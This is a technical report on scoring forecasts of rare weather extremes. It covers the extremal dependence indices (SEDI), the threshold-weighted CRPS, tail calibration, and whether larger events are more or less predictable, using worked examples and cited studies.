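At ρ = 0.5 and p = 1%, the hit rate is 0.129, the false alarm rate is 0.0088 and SEDI is 0.41. At this score, 87% of events come without a warning and 87% of warnings are false, although anyone used to reading correlations would take 0.41 as moderate skill. On a day without a warning, the chance of the event is 0.88%, only slightly below the 1% base rate. Days with a warning are much more dangerous than usual, but a person who relaxes on all the other days gains almost no protection.

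SEDI also falls more slowly with lead time than the other scores. The next table uses the one-in-a-hundred event and the earlier correlation, ρ = e^(−τ/5), and warnings are again as frequent as events. The Peirce skill score is H − F. The last column repeats the Brier skill of the ideal probability forecast from the earlier table.

| Lead time (days) | Hit rate | Threat score | Peirce score | SEDI | Brier skill |
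|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.72 | 0.23 |
| 2 | 24% | 0.14 | 0.23 | 0.56 | 0.097 |
| 3 | 16% | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.45 | 0.046 |
| 5 | 7.5% | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.29 | 0.014 |
| 7 | 4.3% | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.19 | 0.005 |
| 10 | 2.4% | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.001 |

With a cut-off of 0.05, the horizon for this event is 2.9 days by Brier skill, 4.3 days by the threat score, 5.8 days by the Peirce score and 13.8 days by SEDI. The meteorologist Tim Hewson proposed a far stricter horizon for warnings of rare events, the "deterministic limit", which is the lead time at which hits equal misses and false alarms combined. The threat score is then 0.5, and in the Gaussian example it falls to that level after about six hours.

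The SEDI horizon for the rare event is 13.8 days, longer than the 7.5 days found earlier for variance explained, because SEDI roughly follows the correlation ρ, whereas variance explained is ρ². This does not mean the rare event is easier to predict than average conditions. When average skill is also measured by ρ, its horizon is 15.0 days, only slightly longer than that of the rare event. A horizon for extremes based on SEDI is therefore not comparable with a horizon for average conditions based on CRPS or squared error.

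### Warnings must be as frequent as events

These figures all assume that the forecaster warns as often as the event occurs. If ρ stays at 0.5 but she lowers her threshold and warns on 10% of days instead of 1%, that raises the hit rate to 52%, the false alarm rate to 9.6% and SEDI from 0.41 to 0.61, even though she has no new information about the weather.

Ferro and Stephenson described SEDI as harder to hedge than the EDS, where hedging means improving the score without improving the forecasts, but they did not claim that hedging is impossible. As the warning threshold moves, H and F trace out a curve. Forecasters can't improve a score by moving the threshold if the score is the same all along that curve, but the curve's shape differs between systems. Ferro and Stephenson also found that cancelling some warnings at random improves EDI only if EDI is already negative. Their numerical experiments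 suggested the same for SEDI, but they had no proof.

Their solution is to recalibrate the forecasts before computing the index. Here, recalibrating means setting the warning threshold at the level that the forecasts exceed with frequency p, so that warnings and events are equally common. This is different from calibrating probabilities. The analyst reports the original ratio of warnings to events separately, as the frequency bias. *PARDIG* (2026), which presents a system for estimating global rainfall from satellite data, reports both SEDI and frequency bias across a range of rainfall thresholds.

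Recalibration is especially important for models that smooth their forecasts. In the Gaussian example, the mean forecast two days ahead exceeds the event threshold on 0.026% of days. Warning only on those days gives a SEDI of 0.37, and recalibrating the same forecasts raises it to 0.56. Whether a smooth AI model scores higher than a sharper physics-based one could therefore depend on whether the analyst recalibrated them.

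*FuXi-Extreme* (2023), which presents an AI model for forecasting extreme rain and wind, uses SEDI because the threat score tends to zero for extreme events. Its thresholds vary with place and time, which reduces the effect of daily and seasonal cycles. Such thresholds control how often an event occurs in the observations, but a model may still predict it more or less often than that.

Recalibration is not always appropriate. Stephenson and colleagues point out that evaluators judge tornado warning systems on the warnings they actually issue, although these systems are well known to predict too many tornadoes. The recalibrated index shows how good the warnings could be with a different threshold, so someone deciding whether to trust the warnings as issued needs the actual hit rate and frequency bias.

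Papers use the name SEDI for different formulas, so readers also need to check which one a paper used. *YingLong-weather* (2024), on AI forecasts for limited areas, prints the formula for EDI under the name SEDI. The two scores differ little when H and F are small. *Uncovering Insights of Compound Flooding with Data-Driven AI* (2025) uses the name for the share of observed extremes, high and low, that the model also predicted as extremes. This is a hit rate, so false alarms do not lower it. For one-sided warnings at ρ = 0.5 and p = 1%, the hit rate would be 0.13, while SEDI would be 0.41.

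### Objections to the extremal indices

Ebert and Milne argue that only the Peirce score is suitable for rare and severe events. They require a score to correct for lucky guesses, to evaluate predictions against what happened rather than the reverse, and to penalize a miss more than a false alarm. To illustrate the last requirement, they compare two forecasters who each have 5 hits and 500 correct rejections. One has 5 false alarms and 1 miss, and the other has 1 false alarm and 5 misses. The first forecaster's Peirce score is 0.82 and the second's is 0.50, while most of the scores they examine are the same for both.

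Their list of scores omits EDS, EDI and SEDI, so their argument does not rule these out. SEDI is zero for random warnings, depends only on H and F, and also gives the first forecaster the higher score, 0.94 to 0.82 (this report's calculation). It appears to meet all three requirements, at least in their example.

A stronger reason to hesitate about the Peirce score is how it weights misses against false alarms. Each miss lowers the score by one divided by the number of events, and each false alarm lowers it by one divided by the number of non-events. For a one-in-a-hundred event, one miss therefore lowers the score as much as 99 false alarms. This ratio depends only on the base rate, regardless of how harmful the event is or how burdensome the precaution is. With ρ = 0.5, a forecaster would maximize her Peirce score by warning on 27% of days. She would catch 79% of events and raise her score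 from 0.12 to 0.53, but 97% of her warnings would be false. That might be right for a minor precaution against a catastrophe, but it would be absurd for evacuating a city.

Legrand, Naveau and Oesting (2021) object in *Evaluation of binary classifiers for asymptotically dependent and independent extremes* that the two indices of 2011 had no clear link to the theory of how extremes occur together, and that nobody had fully worked out how the estimates converge. They also find the limiting measure behind the EDS hard to explain to practitioners. They start instead from an easily interpreted measure, essentially one minus the threat score.

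Ferro (2007) had already partly answered the theoretical part of this objection. *Verification for deterministic forecasts of rare, binary events* uses extreme-value theory to justify the power law for the joint probability of event and warning under mild conditions, and gives estimators for the law's two constants. The model assumes that warnings are as frequent as events, so it supports the indices only after recalibration.

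The simpler measure also brings back the original problem. Legrand and colleagues prove that if the unpredictable part of the outcome has a heavier tail than the predictable part, every warning rule based on a threshold eventually scores as badly as never warning, even when the forecaster knows the predictable part exactly. They therefore developed a second version that uses only cases in which the forecast and the outcome both exceed a chosen fraction of the threshold. This version can distinguish between such rules, but it is harder to explain.

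*Verification of extreme events in numerical weather prediction* (Haiden, 2014) describes using SEDI for events that occur once or twice a year and studying the most extreme ones case by case. Odak, Perić and Lozuk (2026), in *The Extremal Dependence Index (EDI)*, tested a range of scores on wind forecasts from two similar models. To their surprise, EDI gave a consistent assessment for both frequent and rare events, but it still had some of the known limitations of yes-or-no scores.

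### Ranking days is not the same as stating their risk

SEDI can show which of two systems is better at picking out dangerous days, or how quickly one system loses that ability with lead time, but not whether a stated probability is correct. On the days when the Gaussian forecaster issues a warning at ρ = 0.5, the true chance of the event averages 13%. Suppose a second forecaster has the same signal but divides every probability by a thousand, so she states an average of 0.013% on those days. Both forecasters still rank the days in the same order, so after recalibration they issue the same warnings and have the same SEDI of 0.41. If each claimed that the risk on any given day was no higher than her stated probability, the first would be right and the second would understate the risk by a factor of a thousand.

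## Scoring probability forecasts with the threshold-weighted CRPS

Unlike SEDI, the CRPS tests stated probabilities, but nearly all of its score comes from ordinary thresholds. The threshold-weighted CRPS (twCRPS) applies the same test but gives all or most of the weight to the thresholds that matter to the user.

### Definition and recipe

Gneiting and Ranjan (2011), in *Comparing Density Forecasts Using Threshold- and Quantile-Weighted Scoring Rules*, put a weight inside the integral that defines the CRPS:

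$$twCRPS = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} w(z)\left[F(z) - \mathbf{1}\{y \le z\}\right]^2 dz.$$

Here F is again the forecast distribution, not the false alarm rate. The weight w(z) is never negative, and setting it to 1 everywhere gives back the CRPS. It is usually set to 1 above a threshold t and 0 below, which makes the twCRPS the Brier score summed over the thresholds above t. The idea is as old as the CRPS; Matheson and Winkler suggested it in 1976, according to scoringrules' *Weighted scoring rules*, a page of software documentation.

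With this weight, one can calculate the threshold-weighted CRPS without working out the integral. Wessel, Ferro and colleagues (2025) prove in *Improving Probabilistic Forecasts of Extreme Wind Speeds by Training Statistical Post-Processing Models* that it equals the ordinary CRPS after raising every value below t to t in both the forecast and the outcome.

Suppose a five-member ensemble predicts maximum temperatures of 36, 38, 39, 41 and 44 °C, and the threshold is 40 °C. The table applies the distance form of the CRPS given earlier, using the members as the draws and including each member's zero distance to itself.

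| Score | Members used | Outcome used | Distance to outcome | Half the distance between members | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRPS, outcome 42 | 36, 38, 39, 41, 44 | 42 | 3.20 | 1.52 | 1.68 |
| twCRPS, outcome 42 | 40, 40, 40, 41, 44 | 42 | 1.80 | 0.72 | 1.08 |
| twCRPS, outcome 37 | 40, 40, 40, 41, 44 | 40 | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.28 |

The 0.28 in the last row is the penalty for a false alarm. The ensemble gave a 40% chance of exceeding each threshold between 40 and 41 °C, and a 20% chance for each between 41 and 44 °C. The temperature did not exceed 40 °C, so the integral is 0.4² × 1 + 0.2² × 3 = 0.28. An ensemble with no member above 40 °C would have scored 0 on that day, but 2 on the day that reached 42 °C. The three lowest members could have been 10, 20 and 30 °C without changing any twCRPS in the table.

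### Why scoring only the extreme days rewards exaggeration

If an employer checks only the days that exceeded 40 °C, a forecast of 100% always scores best, which is the forecaster's dilemma again. More generally, if the employer multiplies each day's score by a weight w(y) that depends on the outcome, a forecaster who believes in a density g(y) does best by stating one proportional to w(y)g(y), which favours the heavily weighted outcomes. The twCRPS attaches its weight to the threshold z instead, so every day counts. At each threshold, she is scored with an ordinary Brier score, so she does best by stating the probability she believes. Adding up these scores with weights fixed in advance doesn't change her best forecast.

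A second forecaster in the temperature example might issue an alarming ensemble of 41, 42, 42, 43 and 44 °C. If the outcome is 42 °C, her twCRPS is 0.24, much better than the first ensemble's 1.08. If the outcome is 37 °C, she gets 1.84 and the first ensemble gets 0.28. If these are the only two possible outcomes, her average score is better only when 42 °C occurs on more than 65% of days with these forecasts. She would always score better if only the hot days were counted.

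Wessel and colleagues found the same effect in a trained model. They trained it to correct wind speed forecasts, using an adapted version of a published scheme that multiplies the loss by a weight depending on the observed value. On days with extreme winds, its CRPS was 26.3% better than that of a model trained on the ordinary CRPS. But over all days, it strongly overpredicted extreme winds, and its Brier score for them was 18% worse.

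*Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015) points out that evaluators can safely select cases by the forecast value. For example, they can collect all the days with a forecast probability above 20% and check how often the event followed.

The outcome-weighted CRPS is a proper way to score only the extreme days. It uses only the part of the forecast above the threshold. In the temperature example, this leaves the members 41 and 44, which score 0.75 if the outcome is 42 °C. Exaggerating the chance of the event no longer helps, because that chance has no effect on the score. An ensemble containing only 41 and 44, which treats the event as certain, also gets 0.75. The score therefore measures only predicted severity, and it is undefined when no member exceeds the threshold, which often happens with rare events. Allen and colleagues, who compare this score with the twCRPS, recommend the twCRPS for high-impact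 weather, along with another variant that is identical to it for a sharp threshold and the natural choice of settings.

### Choosing the threshold and the weight

A fixed threshold suits a harm with the same physical limit everywhere, such as the wind speed above which a drone can't fly. It can also keep irrelevant values from affecting the score. *How Wet-Biased Datasets Shape the Training and Mislead the Evaluation* (2026), on very short-range rain forecasts, uses a fixed radar threshold of 10 dBZ, the level at which an echo counts as rain. The radar scale runs down to −32.5 dBZ where there is no echo, and without the threshold, differences among these rainless values would dominate the CRPS.

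When every place has the same threshold, the places that exceed it often dominate the average score. Biegert and colleagues avoided this by using percentiles of each grid point's own weather from 1979 to 2019, so that every place had roughly the same share of extreme days. They pooled all months, so most high temperature extremes fall in the warm season. For their analysis of monthly records, they gave each calendar month its own threshold, subtracted it from both forecast and outcome, and scored the differences above zero. However, local thresholds can count harmless weather as extreme, since the windiest 1% of days in a sheltered valley may cause no damage.

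Evaluators should choose the threshold before they see the results. In *Extreme events evaluation using CRPS distributions*, Taillardat, Fougères and colleagues (2019) simulated a forecaster who exaggerated each day's expected value by half. She scored better than climatology at most thresholds, but worse above about the 96th percentile. Choosing the threshold afterwards could therefore have made either forecast look better.

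The weight can also rise gradually from 0 to 1 around the threshold. Allen gives the normal distribution function as a popular choice, with one parameter for its location and another for its steepness. The same calculation works if one replaces each value z with v(z), a function whose slope is w(z), instead of clipping it. A sharp threshold is easy to interpret, but it ignores everything below the threshold. A smooth weight is better if the damage starts gradually or if nobody knows exactly where it starts.

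### A lower score without more skill

The raw twCRPS falls as the threshold rises, because the integral covers fewer thresholds and the Brier score is smaller for rarer events. The next table shows this for the Gaussian example three days ahead, where ρ = 0.55. The figures are this report's own calculations, made by using the earlier formulas to integrate the Brier terms over all thresholds above t.

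| Threshold t | Base rate | twCRPS, climatology | twCRPS, ideal forecast | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (CRPS) | – | 0.564 | 0.472 | 0.16 |
| 1.645 | 5% | 0.0203 | 0.0189 | 0.070 |
| 2.326 | 1% | 0.00337 | 0.00326 | 0.032 |
| 3.090 | 0.1% | 0.000277 | 0.000274 | 0.009 |

From the first row to the last, the ideal forecast's score improves by a factor of about 1,700, while its skill drops from 0.16 to 0.009. A raw twCRPS is therefore useful only for comparing forecasts at the same threshold, on the same cases and in the same units.

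With the one-in-a-hundred threshold (2.326) and a cut-off of 0.05, the twCRPS horizon is 2.4 days, compared with 5.8 days for the CRPS and 2.9 days for the Brier score for the single event. The twCRPS horizon is the shortest because the score also covers all the rarer events above the threshold.

### Climatology beyond its own record

The simplest climatology counts how often each value occurred in the archive, so it gives zero probability to anything above the archive's highest value. This is a problem when the threshold is set at that record. With a record of 44 °C, the climatology scores 0 on every day that stays below it and 2 on a day that reaches 46 °C.

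If no record is broken during the test period, the reference has a perfect score and the skill formula divides by zero. If one is broken, the reference's score depends only on how far the outcome passed the record. Biegert and colleagues show that forecasts can have the same defect when a model's single-valued forecasts are converted into probabilities using past outcomes from the archive that defines the record. Every model then gets exactly the same score for record-breaking, however informative its forecasts are.

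A changing climate makes a zero probability of breaking a record even less plausible. On the global grid that Biegert and colleagues used, monthly heat records were broken 28,490 times in 2020 and monthly cold records 3,500 times. An evaluator can instead fit a smooth tail to the highest values in the archive, for example with the generalized Pareto distribution, which extreme-value theory supports for values above a high threshold. The reference then gives a new record a non-zero probability, but that probability depends on the fitted shape of the tail, and there are no observations beyond the current record to test it against.

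### Average scores barely register a denied risk

For any weight, a forecast F has a worse expected score than the true distribution G by

$$\int w(z)\left[F(z) - G(z)\right]^2 dz.$$

This follows from the algebra used to show that the Brier score is proper. Errors in the stated probability are squared, so mistaking one small probability for another barely changes the expected score. For example, calling a 1% risk zero adds only 0.0001 to the expected Brier score.

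In the Gaussian example with ρ = 0.5, the correct forecaster has a twCRPS skill of 0.023 above the one-in-a-hundred threshold. The earlier forecaster who divided every probability by a thousand has a skill of −0.005. The twCRPS separates the two, which SEDI could not do, but the gap of 0.028 doesn't show how severely the second forecaster understates the danger.

Taillardat and colleagues give a heavy-tailed example in which one forecaster doubles the true extreme values, another halves them, and both get about the same average CRPS. The table below shows a close variant, partly based on their formula. The true chance of exceeding x is (1 + x/10)^(−10), and each wrong forecast changes only the exponent.

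| Forecast | Value exceeded once in 1,000 | Stated chance of the true 1% event | CRPS | twCRPS above the true 1% level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct (power 10) | 10.0 | 1% | 0.585 | 0.0175 |
| Tail too light (power 20) | 4.1 | 0.01% | 0.678 | 0.0176 |
| Tail too heavy (power 6.12) | 20.9 | 6% | 0.678 | 0.0214 |

The CRPS does not distinguish between the two wrong forecasts, but the twCRPS does. Overstating the risk sixfold makes the twCRPS 22% worse, while understating the risk a hundredfold makes the score only 0.5% worse, even though that is the more dangerous mistake for someone who wants to limit harm.

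Taillardat and colleagues also prove that, for any weighted CRPS and any small number ν, one can construct a forecast whose extreme tail is wrong but whose expected score is within ν of the best possible. Brehmer and Strokorb (2019), in *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties*, extend this to all proper scores. Their argument concerns properties such as the tail index, which describes how slowly the probabilities of ever larger values shrink. If a light-tailed distribution is mixed with a one-in-a-million share of a heavy-tailed one, the tail index changes to the heavy tail's value, because the heavy-tailed part dominates at extreme enough values, but the expected score hardly changes.

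Asking forecasters for the tail index itself would not help, because no scoring function always gives the correct index a strictly better expected score than any other answer. Suppose one did, and consider a mixture of two distributions with different tail indices. As the share of the heavier-tailed distribution rises from 0 to 1, the difference between the expected scores of the two indices changes linearly and switches sign, so the scores are equal at some share between 0 and 1. But the mixture has the heavier tail's index at every share above 0, so that index should have scored strictly better.

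Researchers disagree about how much this matters in practice. Wessel and colleagues reply that the constructed forecast may differ from the truth only at values too extreme to observe, and that statisticians often use proper scores successfully to fit extreme-value distributions. In one of their simulations, they drew 1,000 values from a mixture of a normal distribution and a heavy tail, then tried to recover the normal distribution's location and the tail's index. With the CRPS, they could recover the location but not the index. With the twCRPS above the 90th percentile, the results were relatively sharp for the index but inconclusive for the location.

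Their reply is convincing for tails that show up in the data. It is less reassuring for someone who needs a bound on a harm that has never occurred, because the disputed region is then the one that matters. *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (2024) is more pessimistic. It strengthens Brehmer and Strokorb's result and finds no benefit in using proper scores to assess tail behaviour.

It instead offers a direct calibration check, which compares the number of exceedances with the sum of the forecast probabilities, and the sizes of the exceedances with their forecast distribution. The light-tailed forecaster in the table clearly fails this check. Over 10,000 days, her probabilities for an event with a true daily probability of 1% sum to one, but the event occurs about 100 times. The check still needs enough events to count. *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models*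 (2026) likewise warns that evaluating forecasts of rare events can require large samples even when a suitable score exists.

### Training on the twCRPS

Because the twCRPS is proper, developers can also train models on it without encouraging exaggerated forecasts. Wessel and colleagues tried this with two-day wind forecasts for 124 British weather stations. Their model turned an 18-member ensemble into a probability distribution, typically a normal curve cut off at zero. The distribution's centre and width depended on the ensemble's mean and spread.

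Training on the twCRPS above the 90th percentile improved that score by about 1.3% on average in later data, compared with training on the CRPS. The forecasts became worse elsewhere, and with the normal curve their ordinary CRPS worsened by 3.64%. Training above the 80th percentile gave a smaller gain, about 0.8%, and a smaller loss.

A curve with an adjustable centre and width can't match every part of the real distribution, so fitting the tail better makes the fit worse in the middle. Given enough data, a model that could represent the true distribution exactly would avoid this trade-off, because that distribution would get the best value of both scores.

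Minimizing the CRPS plus 20 times the twCRPS kept nearly all of the tail improvement and cut the loss to 1.58%. Averaging the two trained models' distributions, with 60% of the weight on the CRPS-trained one, also kept most of the gain and avoided most of the loss. With averaging, users can change the balance later without retraining.

The tail gain appeared consistently only when the training set pooled data from enough stations, and training on single stations brought little benefit. Every version also did worse near the 99th percentile. But training on the twCRPS improved tail calibration well above the threshold, generally even where the score did not improve. That may be more useful to someone trying to limit harm than a 1.3% better score.

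### The potential-score variant

Many AI weather models issue a single value, which can't express a 10% risk, so evaluators need another way to assess their forecasts of extremes. *Evaluation of point forecasts for extreme events using consistent scoring functions* (2021) develops a squared error that emphasises high thresholds and is still minimised on average by forecasting the mean. As Biegert and colleagues note, this score arguably favours models trained to predict the mean. *Evaluating Extreme Precipitation Forecasts* (2025) applies the twCRPS to ensembles made from the forecasts at neighbouring grid points, so its results depend on the neighbourhood size the evaluator picks.

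In June 2026, Biegert and colleagues proposed the threshold-weighted potential CRPS, which measures how good probability forecasts could be if they made the best use of single-valued forecasts. They convert the single values into probabilities with EasyUQ, a method that assumes only that a higher forecast never means a lower chance of exceeding any threshold.

Suppose a model predicts 30, 33, 35 and 38 °C on four days, and the outcomes are 31, 41, 36 and 43 °C. The outcome exceeded 40 °C on the second and fourth days. The second day had a lower forecast than the third but was hotter, which contradicts the assumption, so the method pools these two days and gives each a ½ probability of exceeding 40 °C. The fitted probabilities for the four days are 0, ½, ½ and 1. Repeating this at every threshold gives a full distribution for each day, and the twCRPS of these distributions is the potential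 score.

No other set of distributions that respects the ordering has a better average twCRPS on these days, whatever the weight. One fit therefore works for all fixed thresholds, and models trained on different losses can be compared fairly. However, the potential score leaves out calibration. If a model predicts every extreme 10 °C too low but ranks the days correctly, its potential score is unaffected. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (2026) partly addresses this by splitting the threshold-weighted squared error into separate terms for discrimination and miscalibration.

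The potential score is a best case because the fit uses the test outcomes. For a fixed threshold, a mapping fitted to earlier data can never score better on the same days. Biegert and colleagues measured the difference for one AI model and one physics-based model by fitting EasyUQ to 2018–2019 and applying it to 2020. The two models' ranking was largely the same at the 1st and 99th percentiles, but the gap between potential and achieved scores generally widened at more extreme thresholds, especially at short lead times.

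For rare events at long lead times, the optimism can be as large as the skill itself. If n independent forecasts have no connection with the outcomes, EasyUQ still finds some chance ordering in them, and their average skill against the climatology of the same days is

$$\frac{1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \dots + \tfrac{1}{n} - 1}{n-1}$$

at every threshold (the author's own derivation). Biegert and colleagues had 702 forecasts at each grid point for each lead time, which would give useless forecasts a skill of about 0.009, and probably more because weather on neighbouring days is similar. In the Gaussian example, 0.009 is also the true twCRPS skill of the ideal forecast above the one-in-a-hundred threshold five days ahead.

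## When larger events are harder to predict, and when they are easier

Researchers disagree about whether larger events are harder to predict. Bódai (2014), in *Predictability of threshold exceedances in dynamical systems*, found three views in the literature: that stronger extremes are more predictable, that they are less predictable, and that it depends on the system. Much of the disagreement comes from different definitions of an event and different measures of predictability. The rest comes from differences in how large events arise. They are easier to predict if they grow out of unusual conditions that a forecaster can see, and harder if a single unforeseen shock can cause them.

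The Gaussian example supports either of the first two views, depending on the measure. In the next table, ρ stays at 0.5, and the forecaster warns whenever her signal is in its top 10%. The author calculated all figures for the Gaussian example.

| Base rate | Brier skill | Hit rate | Chance of the event after a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.10 | 32% | 32% |
| 1% | 0.034 | 52% | 5.2% |
| 0.1% | 0.009 | 68% | 0.7% |
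| 0.01% | 0.002 | 79% | 0.08% |

The hit rate rises because rarer events tend to follow stronger signals, so fewer come without a warning, but the Brier skill falls because even a strong signal leaves a rare event improbable. A user who can take precautions on one day in ten is therefore better protected against the rarer events, while the same forecasts give almost no benefit to someone who acts only when an event is likely.

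### Sudden jumps and the shape of the tail

Hallerberg and Kantz (2008), in *When are Extreme Events the better predictable, the larger they are?*, studied jumps, meaning rises of at least η standard deviations from one observation to the next. They began with sequences of independent random numbers. The next value in such a sequence is unpredictable, but the current value serves as a precursor to a jump because a low value leaves more room to rise. The sequences differ only in the distribution of their numbers.

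As a forecaster lowers her warning threshold, the hit rate H and the false alarm rate F trace out a curve from (0, 0) to (1, 1), called the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. Random warnings lie on its diagonal. Hallerberg and Kantz measured predictability by the slope of the curve near the origin, where the forecaster warns only after the most telling precursor. If q is the probability of the event after that precursor and p is the base rate, Bayes' theorem gives

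$$\text{slope} = \frac{q/(1-q)}{p/(1-p)}.$$

The slope is thus the factor by which the precursor multiplies the odds of the event. Larger events are more predictable, in this sense, if the slope increases with η. Differentiating its logarithm gives their criterion:

$$\frac{\partial \ln q}{\partial \eta} - \frac{1-q}{1-p}\,\frac{\partial \ln p}{\partial \eta} > 0.$$

For rare events, the fraction in the middle is close to 1, so the criterion requires the probability after the precursor to fall by a smaller percentage than the base rate does. In the Gaussian example with ρ = 0.5 and a signal of 2 as the precursor, the base rate falls by a factor of ten between the one-in-a-hundred and the one-in-a-thousand event. The probability after the signal falls by a factor of only eight, from 6.3% to 0.8%, and the slope rises from 6.6 to 8.0. By this criterion the larger event is easier to predict,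 even though it remains very unlikely after the signal.

Hallerberg and Kantz found that larger jumps were easier to predict when the numbers followed a Gaussian distribution, and harder to predict when they followed a Pareto distribution, which has a power-law tail. When the distribution had exponential tails on both sides, predictability did not depend significantly on jump size. They checked the formulas against simulations of ten million numbers, using only jump sizes that occurred at least 1,000 times.

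The difference comes from how large jumps are most likely to arise. With Gaussian numbers, one very extreme value is much less likely than two moderately extreme ones, so a jump of four standard deviations typically starts about two below the mean and ends about two above it. Larger jumps start from lower, more unusual values. With exponential tails, a jump is equally likely to start anywhere between the centre and a point one full jump below it. Pareto numbers have a lower limit and a heavy upper tail, so a huge jump needs only one huge new value. The starting value is then almost no help in predicting the jump, and the slope for the best precursor falls towards 1 as the jump grows.

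The next table gives the hit rate when the forecaster warns on the lowest 10% of starting values (the author's own calculation). Random warnings would catch 10% of jumps.

| Distribution of the numbers | Jumps of at least 2 standard deviations | Jumps of at least 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 52% | 90% |
| Exponential on both sides | 56% | 72% |
| Pareto, power 3 | 14% | 13% |

The results in the exponential row improve with event size, though more slowly than those in the Gaussian row, so the finding of no dependence in that case does not hold for every measure taken from the ROC curve. Even for Gaussian numbers, the criterion depends on the precursor chosen. For large jumps, it is positive only if the starting value is more than about η/2 standard deviations below the mean. A mildly low start becomes less informative as the jump grows, because larger jumps usually start from lower values.

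Hallerberg and Kantz also tested the idea on 12.5 million measurements of air velocity in a turbulent jet. Changes in velocity over 144 time steps had a nearly Gaussian distribution, while changes over 10 steps had roughly exponential tails. When the researchers predicted large increases in these changes, the ROC curves for different event sizes almost coincided for the 10-step data and lay further apart for the 144-step data. The distribution therefore mattered in correlated data too, although they predicted across a gap of 285 steps to limit the influence of short-range persistence.

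### Threshold crossings and the source of the shock

Most harms happen when a quantity crosses a threshold, not when it jumps. A river floods when it is high, whether or not it rose suddenly. Hallerberg and Kantz studied threshold crossings in a second paper the same year and found that larger events were easier to predict, even with a power-law tail. According to *Predictability of fat-tailed extremes* (Bódai and Franzke, 2017), the power-law series was made by generating a correlated Gaussian series and replacing its largest value with the largest of a set of Pareto numbers, its second largest with the second largest, and so on.

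This construction largely determines the result. The replacement changes the values but not their order, so the top 1% of days are the same days before and after. A forecaster can also use the old signals, because their order has not changed either. The ROC curve for an event of a given rarity is therefore exactly the Gaussian one (the author's own argument). This doesn't hold for jumps, because stretching the scale changes which pairs of days differ most.

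Bódai and Franzke instead put the heavy tail into the shocks that drive the series. In the simplest version,

$$x_n = \varphi x_{n-1} + \xi_n,$$

where φ is the share of the previous value that persists and ξ is a new random shock. They measured predictability by the ROC curve's shortest distance from the perfect corner, where H = 1 and F = 0:

$$D = \min \sqrt{F^2 + (1-H)^2}.$$

The score D is 0 for perfect warnings and 0.71 for random ones, so lower values mean better predictions. With Gaussian shocks, crossings of higher thresholds were easier to predict. With power-law shocks, D eventually rose with the threshold, so the most extreme crossings were harder to predict. Bódai and Franzke believed this was the first report of a process that becomes less predictable at higher thresholds, and they could not explain it.

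At least the level that D approaches follows from a short argument (the author's own derivation). Suppose the chance of a shock larger than z shrinks like z^(−α). At a very high threshold, nearly every crossing then has one of two causes. Either the previous value was so large that the persisting share φ of it exceeds the threshold alone, or one enormous new shock arrived. The first case requires a previous value above the threshold divided by φ, and it accounts for a share φ^α of all crossings. A forecaster can catch these with almost no false alarms. The remaining share, 1 − φ^α, comes without warning, however long she has watched the series. With φ = ½ and α = 1, half of all extreme crossings are unpredictable one step ahead.

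The limiting ROC curve is then a straight line from (0, φ^α) to (1, 1), which gives

$$D \to \frac{1-\varphi^{\alpha}}{\sqrt{1+(1-\varphi^{\alpha})^2}}.$$

In Bódai and Franzke's case with φ = ½ and α = ½, the limit is 0.28, consistent with their calculated values of 0.26 to 0.285. The formula also fits their observation that the most extreme events were more predictable when the tail was heavier. A heavier tail therefore makes larger events harder to predict than smaller ones, but the largest events can still be more predictable than they would be with a somewhat lighter power-law tail.

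A heavy tail alone does not make larger events harder to predict. Bódai and Franzke constructed a second process with the same long-run distribution, but with Gaussian shocks whose size grows with the current value. Large values therefore develop from values that are already large, and D fell as the threshold rose. The two processes used different time steps, so only the directions of their trends can be compared. Still, a forecaster could not tell which trend to expect from a histogram of past outcomes without also knowing whether extremes usually build up or arrive in a single shock.

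The forecaster also needs to observe the build-up in enough detail. When Bódai and Franzke told the forecaster of the second process only whether the current value was above or below its median, higher thresholds became harder to predict, even though the process was the same. Knowing only whether a day is in the upper or lower half doesn't distinguish a high day from an exceptional one.

Trends at moderate thresholds can also reverse at higher ones. When α was just below 2, the shocks had a nearly Gaussian centre and a power-law tail that appeared only at very large values, and D first fell and then rose as the threshold increased. Someone who tested a warning system on moderately extreme events would see it improve with event size and might wrongly expect it to work even better for the rarest ones.

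Bódai and Franzke conjecture that larger events are harder to predict only when shocks have a power-law tail and do not depend on the current state. They support this with simulated cases from one family of linear equations but have not proved it. Infinite variance does not explain the effect, because larger events were still harder to predict when power-law shocks had finite variance. Rarity does not explain it either, because D is identical for predicting that a value will exceed a threshold and predicting that it will not.

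A precursor can also show how heavy-tailed the distribution of event sizes is. In an earlier study that Bódai and Franzke discuss, researchers used the category of an online item, such as music or sport, to predict how much attention it would get. The categories had different power-law exponents, so as the threshold rose, those with heavier tails supplied a growing share of the items above it. The category therefore became more informative, and larger events became easier to predict.

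### Error growth in chaotic systems

The random shocks in these models stand for everything the forecaster can't see. In a deterministic chaotic system there are no shocks, and uncertainty comes from small errors in the starting state. On average, such an error grows in proportion to e^(λt) while it remains small, where λ is the largest Lyapunov exponent. The Lyapunov time, 1/λ, is the time in which the error grows about 2.7-fold. If an initial error δ becomes intolerable when it reaches Δ, the forecast lasts for about

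$$T = \frac{1}{\lambda}\ln\frac{\Delta}{\delta}.$$

Measuring the starting state ten times more precisely adds only 2.3 Lyapunov times.

The exponent λ is an average over the whole system, so it can't show whether errors grow differently before extremes. Researchers test this with the finite-time Lyapunov exponent, which measures the average growth rate of a small error from one starting state over a fixed period. In *Predictability of extreme values in geophysical models*, Sterk, Holland and colleagues (2012) compared these exponents for starting states that led to extremes and for other states. They used three models and looked at extremes of quantities such as convection, energy and wind speed. Errors grew faster before extremes in some cases and more slowly in others. Whether they grew faster or more slowly depended on the quantity, the set of states the system visits in the long run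 and the lead time, so the researchers concluded that no general statement was possible.

Bódai's 2014 study used Edward Lorenz's 1984 model, a small chaotic system with three variables: the strength of the westerly jet stream and two components of the large eddies that carry heat towards the poles. Bódai generated about five million data points, divided the possible states into bins and counted how often the jet's strength exceeded a threshold after states in each bin. A state triggered a warning if that frequency was high enough.

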